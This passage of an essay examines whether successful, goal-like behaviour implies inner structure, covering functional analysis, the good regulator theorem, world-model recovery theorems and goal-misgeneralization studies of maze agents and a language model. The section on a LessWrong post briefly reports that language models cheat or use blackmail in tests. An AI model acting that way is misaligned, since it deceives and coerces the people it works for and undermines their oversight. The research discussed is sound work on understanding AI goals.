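Cummins's functional analysis can describe the organisation that the table lacks. We explain a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they combine. According to *Dispositionalism and dysfunction*, an item's function on this view is its causal contribution to the workings of some system. More formally, the function of *x* in a system *S* is to φ, relative to an analysis of *S*'s capacity to ψ, if *x* can φ in *S* and the analysis adequately explains *S*'s capacity to ψ partly by appealing to *x*'s capacity to φ in *S*.

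A child adding 47 and 85 on paper recalls that 7 and 5 make 12, writes the 2 and carries the 1. In the next column to the left, she adds 4, 8 and the carried 1, and writes 13 to get 132. Each step is much simpler than adding long numbers. With 100 sums of single digits and the ability to carry, she can add numbers of any length, given enough paper and time. A table of answers for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries and would be useless for longer ones.

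Cummins contrasts this kind of explanation with explanation by laws. In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull* (1983), he argues that causal laws are suitable for explaining changes of state, but that psychologists mainly have to explain capacities. A law might explain why the child started writing when her teacher spoke, but not how she is able to add.

For Cummins, an analysis is more illuminating if the component capacities are much simpler than the whole and different in kind, and if their organisation is complex. The lookup table does well on the first two, since matching remarks and fetching replies are nothing like conversing. But its organisation is trivial, and we have to go back to the programmers to explain why the replies make sense. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) agrees with Cummins that functional analysis is mainly for explaining what a system can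 do now, but argues that he was wrong to treat history as irrelevant to function.

### Are these analyses unfinished descriptions of mechanisms?

The account of how the child adds doesn't mention any part of her brain. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* separates two questions about a capacity: which other capacities of the whole system give rise to it, and what composition of the system does. Carrying is something the whole child does, and a teacher can know that she does it without knowing how her brain produces this ability.

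Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out. Once researchers fill in the missing structure, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, an online post about the paper, Piccinini concludes that psychology is not independent of neuroscience, because psychologists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

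Daniel Weiskopf challenges this in *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020). Psychologists and neuroscientists use different basic concepts, account for different experimental results and test their models in different ways, so the models may not fit together neatly. The child's mistakes illustrate the difference in evidence. If she writes 122 instead of 132, her teacher can tell she forgot to carry, and a brain scan would add little. Piccinini and Craver could accept this, because their claim is about what an analysis describes, not where the evidence for it comes from.

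An analysis whose steps matched no distinct parts would be more awkward for them, for example if the same nerve cells took part in both recalling sums and carrying digits. In *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Weiskopf asks how far psychological and neural models can differ about causal structure, and what we should do when they conflict. Sergio Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, treats both kinds of explanation as explanation by idealised models. On this view, missing detail need not be a defect, just as a map of the underground can leave out most of the streets without being unfinished.

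*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the disagreement may be about tasks. If what a task is doesn't depend on any mechanism, analysing the task is different from describing a mechanism. That seems right for adding, which would be the same task even if nobody could do it. But "this child carries" is a claim about what she does when she adds, and it would be false if nothing in her kept track of the carried digit. So even if psychology is independent of neuroscience, a true analysis of how she adds rules out some mechanisms, including a memorised table of answers.

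### How a belief can guarantee a cause

Stoutland's distinction between descriptions did not fully settle one problem. If activity in Ruth's nerves and muscles was enough to make her pick up the umbrella, her belief seems to have contributed nothing. Some functionalists answer that the belief *is* the brain state that plays the role. Then the belief does cause the movement, but if Ruth and an android both expect rain, they are not, strictly speaking, in the same state. Others identify the belief with the property of having *some* state that plays the role. Ruth and the android can share that property, but it is harder to see how it could make her arm move.

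In 1990 Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed that such a property can explain an action without itself producing it, in what they called a program explanation. Suppose that water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass by hitting a weak spot, but the temperature of the water made it practically certain that *some* molecules would hit hard enough to break it. Similarly, a computer program ensures that a circuit will be in states that drive its currents, though the program doesn't drive them itself.

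On this account, certain nerve cells moved Ruth's arm, while her belief and desire guaranteed that she had some inner states tending to make her take the umbrella. A neuroscientist who followed the cells could explain this particular movement in great detail, but he might not be able to tell from their record whether Ruth would still have taken the umbrella if one of them had died overnight. Someone who knew only that she expected rain and wanted to stay dry could say that she probably would have, because other cells would probably have taken its place. They could also say that she would have looked for a raincoat if the umbrella had been missing.

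*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a driver who intends to go home. If her usual road had been closed, the intention would still have got her there by another route. In the experiment, 54 people explained what vehicles did in 14 traffic scenes, and 382 others judged the explanations. People tended to rate an explanation more highly the more it seemed to be about purpose. The researchers suggest that purposes are useful because they pick out causes that still operate when circumstances change. But people's approval doesn't show that they had found such a cause in any particular vehicle. They can be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong about what the vehicle would do if a road were closed.

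Critics can complain that Jackson and Pettit make beliefs relevant only by admitting that beliefs cause nothing. Some philosophers avoid this admission by counting one thing as a cause of another if the second depends on the first in the right way, whether or not the first exerts any force. By that standard, Ruth's belief is a cause.

A different worry is that the explanation is empty. If wanting to stay dry is by definition a state that makes people who expect rain take umbrellas, we seem to be explaining why Ruth took an umbrella by her tendency to take umbrellas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply, that mental states also have effects that don't follow from their definitions. Even without those effects, we learn something from the explanation, because Ruth might instead have taken the umbrella because she had promised to return it to a friend, and then she would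 have taken it on a sunny day too.

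## An agent that succeeds at many goals: theorems from success to inner structure

Block's lookup table could keep up a conversation for an hour without containing anything that played the role of a belief. Some AI researchers have asked whether another kind of success would rule out such machines. To reach many different goals in surroundings that partly depend on chance, a system might need to contain a model of those surroundings and use it to choose its actions. If someone could prove this, we could learn a good deal about a system's mechanism just by watching it succeed.

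### Garrabrant's question

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked on the LessWrong forum whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to the LessWrong page *Agent-Structure Problem*, which collects work on the question, such an architecture usually involves some kind of search. Garrabrant thought the question was badly specified because he didn't know exactly what either phrase should mean. The answer would be trivially yes if behaviour counted as agent-like only when an agent-like architecture was required to produce it. He wanted definitions that made the answer yes and also worth knowing.

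He didn't think a giant lookup table was a direct counterexample. Perhaps finding a table that behaves like an agent requires something with an agent-like architecture, such as Block's programmers, who thought up each reply. Even if a program printed every possible table, something would still have to pick out the right one. His longer conjecture was that if a program behaves like an agent, there is an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

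This rescues the conjecture but makes it much less informative about mechanism. The robot that drove ten metres to its charger by following a stored list also had a planner in its history, namely its programmer. So we can accept Garrabrant's conjecture and still not know whether the machine itself plans.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth 2022) hopes someone will prove that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. The search process would be a component that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and has almost no other contact with the rest of the system. The world model would be a separate component that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The proof would have to show that the system actually contains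 these parts, not just that it acts as if it did. Wentworth calls the form of the queries a wide-open question, and gives only a rough idea of how to make "very probably" precise.

In the comments, Alex Flint raised some difficult cases. A virus can make a whole population cough. A computer with a timed attack program can take over thousands of others, although it has no world model and plans nothing. Other commenters replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and engineers patch software.

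Flint also described a planner that never stores its beliefs about the world as a model. It starts with some plan and repeatedly samples possible models of the world, scoring each by how well it fits the evidence. After each sample, it adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work best if that model were true, giving more weight to models with better scores. He argued that it should eventually reach the same plan as a system that worked out its beliefs first. This planner uses information about the world, so it challenges only the claim that modelling and planning must be separate parts. It would generally need more computation, and Flint wondered whether the most efficient planner would have to separate modelling from planning.

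In April 2024 Alex Altair sketched what a precise theorem might look like. We run every policy (any rule for turning observations into actions) across a class of environments. We then keep the policies that come within δ of ideal performance by time *t* and have a description no longer than *n*. Altair hoped that the surviving policies would become more agent-like as we run them for longer and demand better performance.

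The limit on length is meant to exclude lookup tables, which, like Block's, grow exponentially with the number of steps. The class of environments also matters, because if it contained only mazes without loops, a policy of keeping to the left-hand wall would always succeed. Altair deliberately left the measure of performance unspecified, and he did not define the degree of agent structure, which the theorem would be about, so he didn't claim to have stated even a conjecture.

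### What the good regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share the same structure. This became known as the good regulator theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports over 1,700 citations of the paper, but argues that it makes misleading claims and never clearly states what it proves.

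The proof concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to the state, and an outcome that depends on both. The best regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another. Both actions must lead to the same outcome, since otherwise the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing one of them. A best regulator without this unnecessary randomness therefore always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

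That is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a blackout blind makes a bedroom equally dark in sun and in cloud. The best regulator always lowers it, so by this definition a device that only lowers the blind is a model of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the theorem, like a related principle, counts even systems that use no internal model as having one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, point out that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks without an apparent model, which suggests that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting.

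The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the theorem's regulator never sees the outcome, whereas a thermostat measures the temperature it controls. Low entropy also means only that the outcome varies little, so a heater that kept the bedroom at exactly 40 °C would score as well as one that kept it at 20 °C.

### Wentworth's repair

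In 2021 Wentworth proposed a stronger theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He assumed that the regulator receives only some evidence about the system's state, rather than the state itself. He also replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The best regulator without unnecessary variation then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and discarded the evidence. This is still a result about behaviour, because the regulator need not calculate those probabilities.

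Wentworth got a result about the regulator's internal structure by making the evidence arrive in two stages. The regulator has to decide what to remember from the first stage before it learns in the second which problem it faces. For example, suppose each push on a sticky door has a fixed chance of opening it, which a robot doesn't know. In the morning the robot watches ten pushes. In the afternoon it must choose between bets on future pushes, but it doesn't know in advance which bets it will be offered.

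The morning's record could be any of 1,024 sequences of successes and failures. The order doesn't matter, because every push has the same chance of success, but the number of successes does. If the possible bets are varied enough, the best choices for any two totals will differ on at least one bet. A robot that chooses as well as possible and remembers no more than it needs must therefore distinguish exactly eleven cases, one for each total from 0 to 10. Each case corresponds to one of the eleven sets of beliefs it could reasonably have about the door. It could store the number of failures instead, or use some other code, but its memory must contain the same information.

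This result does restrict the mechanism. It shows that the robot must use the information it stores, because the morning's pushes can affect the afternoon's choices only through its memory. But Wentworth assumes part of the mechanism at the start, namely a memory between two stages and a penalty for keeping information in it. He also requires perfect choices and no wasted memory, so the theorem doesn't apply to a rat that remembers roughly how the door behaved, along with the colour of the paint.

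Wentworth wasn't sure whether even his result about behaviour would hold if the aim were low entropy. The difficulty is that two outcomes can each be predictable but unpredictable together. A regulator that always produces one result on Mondays and another on Tuesdays is predictable each day, but the outcome still varies over the week, so the best action on Monday depends on what happens on Tuesday. In January 2025 Alfred Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold for low entropy. As a regulator shifts from always taking one action to always taking another, the entropy never falls below the lower of its two end values, so randomising can't beat the better of the two actions. Harwood stresses that his theorem, like the original, is about behaviour. It implies nothing about a regulator's inner structure except that it must be able to produce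 the behaviour.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues assume that an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, but nothing about how it works. They then show how to work out the agent's surroundings from its choices.

The surroundings have a finite number of states, and the agent always knows the current state. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth *n* is the number of them in the sequence. A goal may also be to complete any one of several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault.

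Richens and colleagues allow the agent to make mistakes, but its chance of reaching any goal up to depth *n* must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If a perfect agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, with a known limit on the error.

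The sticky door shows how the recovery works. It has two states, open and shut, and the robot has two actions, push and pull. Pulling always shuts an open door, while pushing an open door or pulling a shut one does nothing. Pushing a shut door opens it with probability 0.7. The robot has learned through long practice to choose perfectly, but we don't know the 0.7 probability and can't look inside the robot.

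We start with the door open and ask the robot to do one of two things:

- Start with a pull, then make ten pushes at the shut door, of which **at most** *r* open it.
- Start with a push, then make ten pushes at the shut door, of which **more than** *r* open it.

After each success, the robot has to pull the door shut before the next attempt. Neither of its possible first moves counts as an attempt, because the door is already open. The first move only commits the robot to one of the two alternatives, so it reveals which one is more likely to succeed.

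| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* successes | Opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | push |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | push |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | pull |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | pull |

The robot switches from pushing to pulling when *r* reaches 7. A perfect agent would switch there only if the chance of opening the door were between about 0.645 and 0.741, so we know the chance to within about a tenth without touching the door. When the question covers 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70 and the range narrows to 0.694–0.704.

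An imperfect robot might choose the slightly worse alternative near the switching point. If δ is 0.2, the same choices about ten pushes would tell us only that the chance is between about 0.62 and 0.76. In general, if *P* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a true probability of 0.7, this guarantees the following:

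| Depth of goals *n* | Error at most, δ = 0 | Error at most, δ = 0.5 | Error at most, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

So we can extract a fairly accurate model even from an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, provided it does so over long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in a thousand times, the upper bound on the error at a depth of 101 is more than four times the probability itself, even for a perfect agent. An agent can therefore be very competent and still contain almost no information about rare events.

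At a depth of 1 the formula gives no useful limit, because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method can recover any of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that only ever has to bring something about with its very next action, even if it always chooses perfectly. A robot that wants the door open at the next step will push it when it is shut, whether a push works nine times in ten or once in ten. We learn that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but not how likely either is. With longer goals, the robot has to weigh a run of successes against a run of failures, so its choice depends on the actual chance that a push works.

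Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests recovery doesn't require unusually reliable agents, although the environment was tiny.

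The original theorem did not cover agents that choose at random or agents that can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For random agents, δ must be below one half. In the door example, a robot could toss a coin to choose its opening move and then carry out whichever alternative it had committed itself to. It would succeed exactly half the time whatever the door was like. The highest possible success rate is 100%, so this robot always does at least half as well as the best one, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

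### Does the agent contain the model we recovered?

The recovery method uses only the agent's choices, although the title *General agents contain world models* suggests that the model is somewhere inside the agent. Two different robots could make the choices in the door example. One stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate which alternative is more likely to succeed. The other has a ten-entry table, with "push" for each value of *r* from 0 to 6 and "pull" for each value from 7 to 9. After the opening move, both robots shut the door whenever it is open and push it whenever it is shut.

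We can recover the same estimate from either robot. If we change the stored 0.7 to 0.2, the first robot will switch at 2 instead of 7, and all its choices will change to suit a much stickier door. Nothing in the other robot's table corresponds to that number, and changing one entry leaves the other nine the same. That robot also can't use the estimate we recovered from it. It has no entry for twelve pushes, although we could work out the right answer from its table.

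Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning. They also distinguish how the environment actually works, which they recover, from any picture of it that the agent itself might use. To recover that picture, they would have to assume that the agent has one and acts fairly consistently on it.

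Richens and colleagues have a partial reply. An agent's choices depend on its inner activity, so any information we can extract from the choices must also be in that activity. Their theorem recovers facts about the real environment, unlike older results, which show that a consistent agent acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires. One could attribute beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random. The table robot, for example, has seven "push" entries because of how its door behaves, and a robot suited to a door that opens three times in ten would need a different table.

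The reply shows that the agent contains the information, but not that any part of the agent represents the door's behaviour or that the agent consults such a part. Richens and colleagues present their theorem partly as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations. Brooks could accept that the robot must contain the information and still deny that it represents anything explicitly.

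The case for an explicit model is stronger if we also limit the agent's size. The table robot could replace its ten entries with the rule "push if *r* is less than 7". It would need a second rule with 14 in place of 7 to handle twenty pushes, and a third with 70 to handle a hundred. A single rule covers all three cases if it tells the robot to push when *r* is less than 0.7 times the number of pushes. The 0.7 is the chance of opening the door, and changing it would change the robot's choices in all three cases. This is only a small example, but it supports Altair's idea that success at many goals and a short description might together require the structure that neither requires alone.

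These theorems are all consistent with conclusion (a), that a purpose does not determine a single mechanism. The calculating robot and the table robot both succeed, and so could a planner like Flint's. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does count against (b), that a purpose does not narrow the range of mechanisms at all, because any mechanism that succeeds at goals of a given depth must carry enough information to determine the relevant probabilities within a stated error. But the theorem assumes success at many long goals. An explanation such as "it pushed the door in order to get out" mentions only one goal and might well be true of an agent that looks a single step ahead.

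### Language models as collections of circuits

In March 2026, the LessWrong post *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* argued that large language models had become very capable without any apparent agent structure. Its author would have expected in 2019 that systems this capable would pursue goals ruthlessly, but thought the models of early 2026 mostly did not.

The proposed explanation is that a language model is a huge collection of small circuits, parts of the network that each carry out a short computation. The network produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its number of layers limits how many steps a circuit can take before the next token appears. The model selects circuits that suit the problem and chains them together. The model differs from Block's machine, which needs a separate stored reply for every conversation, because a single circuit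 can handle many inputs.

The post's evidence for this picture is mainly behavioral. When a model fails at a task, it often tries one strategy after another and seldom uses the details of the failure to devise a better one. When models cheat or use blackmail in tests, they seem to do it opportunistically, without hiding it carefully or making it part of a larger plan. The author infers from this, much more speculatively, that developers could make a model safe by finding its bad circuits and suppressing them one by one.

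Several commenters accepted the picture but not the conclusions. David Mannheim replied that people are agents even though they too have very limited short-term memory and mostly rely on shallow rules of thumb. The author had argued that a model can pass only about ten bits of information from one step to the next, because each step produces a single token. Other commenters pointed out that later steps can also read much of the network's earlier internal activity, which carries far more information. Another observed that logic gates are shallow circuits too, and enough of them can run any program. The author agreed that the conclusions were more speculative than the picture, and had already admitted in the post that they hadn't worked out how writing out long reasoning would affect the picture.

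A similarly named essay, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), makes a claim about behaviour that is easier to test. It proposes that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict models' failures better than it predicts people's. One could test this by comparing how much worse models and people play "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules, than chess itself. If models fail at unfamiliar tasks, they don't meet the condition in Richens and colleagues' theorem for those tasks, so we can't infer from the theorem that they contain the corresponding model of the world.

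The March post isn't a counterexample to that theorem, because the information about the world could be spread across many shallow circuits. It would be a better counterexample to Wentworth's conjecture if language models robustly steered the world towards their goals. But the post argues that they mostly don't, so they may not satisfy the conjecture's premise. The post also infers from the models' clumsy behavior that they contain no planner. That inference is doubtful, because Leela's network often rejected a checkmate that it had found.

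## Networks that find their way through a grid: measuring behaviour and looking inside

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that succeeds at goals we have set and can list. When a network learns from rewards instead, we can watch it succeed thousands of times without knowing which goal it has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a cartoon mouse in a maze.

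### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes. The network earned a reward whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right-hand corner. After training, the researchers put the cheese in random places. The mouse could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

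During training, "it went there to get the cheese" and "it went there to get to the corner" fitted every run equally well. We knew the purpose of the three robots' behaviour and had to find the mechanism, but here the behaviour in training didn't even show which purpose to ascribe. Moving the cheese, like spoiling the rats' pellets, created a situation in which the two explanations predicted different behaviour.

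The rewards fitted both goals too, so the network's design and the training method must have made one easier to learn than the other. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, networks trained on larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. Even "it goes to the corner" may be too simple a description. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares. In some new mazes it went to the corner, and in others to the cheese. The maze has since become a standard test, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of it.

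In another of the games, CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether it was trying to reach the wall or simply to go right, the researchers made the wall passable. The character ran through it all 114 times it got there.

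This experiment also shows that looking for goals inside a network can mislead. The CoinRun network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. Anyone who took the critic to contain the network's goal would have wrongly expected the character to stop at the wall or come back to it.

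### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

A network that goes to the wrong place may be pursuing the wrong goal or may be unable to navigate. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable its path would be from an agent pursuing a goal and from a device following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, a policy that always went to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9 per cent of being goal-directed, as did one that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else. They use "goal-directed" to describe only behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

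In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also use "goal-directed" to describe behaviour alone. They propose a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, in which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its actions by supposing that it is trying to bring about that outcome.

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. We score its behaviour in three steps:

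1. We give each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, we find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here, that means going towards the cheese with some fixed probability *q*. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything else about the mouse, and allowing every level of success means that a clumsy mouse can still count as goal-directed.
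3. We choose the *q* that best predicts what the mouse does, and compare the prediction with a coin toss.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, its score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) − ln ½,

which is highest when *q* = *p*. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese four times in five, this is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

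We can use the same method to score the mouse for a different goal, such as reaching the right-hand end of the corridor:

| Mouse | Cheese always on the right: score for cheese | Cheese always on the right: score for right end | Cheese on either side: score for cheese | Cheese on either side: score for right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
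| Goes to the cheese four times in five | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

When the cheese is always on the right, every mouse scores the same for both goals, so the measure can't distinguish the goals any better than Langosco's group could during training. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the situations in which someone observes the system.

The scores also depend on how hard the goal is to reach. In one test, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. An agent that acted perfectly scored lower as the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four. More kinds of behaviour would reach the larger goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

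MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a means can score as highly as the end it serves. Suppose a mouse's movements can affect whether it gets cheese only through whether it pulls a string. If we allow any assignment of values to the outcomes, the mouse's score for the string must be at least as high as its score for the cheese. So we can't tell from the measure alone that the mouse pulls the string for the sake of the cheese. To find out, we would have to disconnect the string and see whether the mouse kept pulling it.

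### Objections to scoring behaviour

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In some of its examples, behaviour can't provide any evidence of a goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that searches every corner for it and a mouse that wanders both score 0 for cheese. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, nothing it does can show whether it wanted to be swallowed.

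These cases resemble Scheffler's cat, which crouches in front of an empty mousehole. MacDermott and colleagues have a good reply. They treat the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. We can often get the missing evidence, for example by putting cheese in the grid.

It is harder to decide how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could offer it cream cheese, or cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow, and each test would rule out some descriptions. But there will always be more detailed descriptions that no test has yet told apart, so when we speak of *the* goal, we should say which alternatives we have excluded. This doesn't make every claim about goals subjective, since moving the cheese clearly showed whether the mouse was heading for the cheese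 or the corner.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one turns away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The first mouse may in turn be allowing for what the second will conclude. Methods exist for analysing such contests, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In practice, this seriously limits how well we can score systems that deal with people or with one another, though a mouse in such a contest could still want the cheese.

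Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, admitting that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if we treat its own actions as the outcome. We would therefore learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes. But once we have chosen the outcome, the score doesn't depend on who calculates it. If the outcome is cheese, which can be on either side, the mouse that always goes right scores 0.

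Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a different kind of limit in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). How much we can infer about an agent's goals depends on how far its picture of the world may differ from reality, and on how far its new surroundings differ from those in which we have watched it. For example, a delivery robot that always goes round a crowded hall may be avoiding people, or its map may wrongly show the door as locked. Both explanations fit its past behaviour, but only the first would lead us to expect it to go through the hall when the hall is empty. If we could assume that its map was accurate, we could rule out the second explanation.

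To know what the robot is trying to do, we therefore need to know what it takes its environment to be, which we can't learn from Richens and colleagues' theorem.

### Objections to looking for a goal inside

Rajcic and Søgaard are also doubtful about finding goals inside a system. Two systems may seek cheese by entirely different means, so a probe that works on one may be useless on the other. This applies conclusion (a), that a purpose does not fix one mechanism, to the tools for finding goals. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese as such. In a similar case, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

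Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be detected from its connection strengths. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from those strengths. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The networks only sorted data points, so by Butlin's standard they, like AlexNet, had no goals. The classifier also received only the raw connection strengths, which can differ greatly between networks that do the same thing. Researchers who use probes usually record a network's activity while it works on a known problem. Here, they could probably have identified each network's task by running it on a few examples.

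Another of their arguments is more persuasive. They cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had got through a task, and infer that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If they are right, those mice are not goal-directed in Shea's sense. But that would mean that looking inside can show an explanation by an inner goal to be false.

### A language model crossing a grid

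Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two approaches to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a text grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time after writing out its reasoning. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

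They let the model see the whole grid because it did badly when they hid the unexplored squares. It kept retracing its steps and walking into walls, which would have made it hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of a goal. Even with the whole grid visible, its moves got worse as the task got harder. On the smallest grids, an average of 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest.

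The researchers then changed the grids in four ways that left them equally difficult. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. The researchers concluded that the model's behaviour depended on features relevant to the task rather than on incidental features of particular grids.

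Swapping the start and the goal moves the target, much as Langosco's group moved the cheese, but this time the agent followed it. The evidence from mirroring is weaker. If the original goals lay to the left about as often as to the right, a model with a slight preference for going right would do better on some grids and worse on others, both before and after mirroring, so its average performance could stay the same.

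The researchers used another set of grids to test how the model treated keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

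The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a network rewarded only for opening chests. After training where keys were scarce, the network went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use. "It is trying to reach the goal square" is a good explanation of most of what the language model did, but it leaves out the effect of keys on its route.

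### What the probes found, and what they could not show

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the language model's activity just before it started reasoning and just after it finished. One kind of probe took this activity and a square's coordinates, and classified the square as a wall, the goal, the agent or empty. It was right about 75 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 60 per cent afterwards. The resulting map was blurred, often with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal. Even on the largest grids, though, the probe's best estimates of the goal's and agent's positions were off by less than two steps on average.

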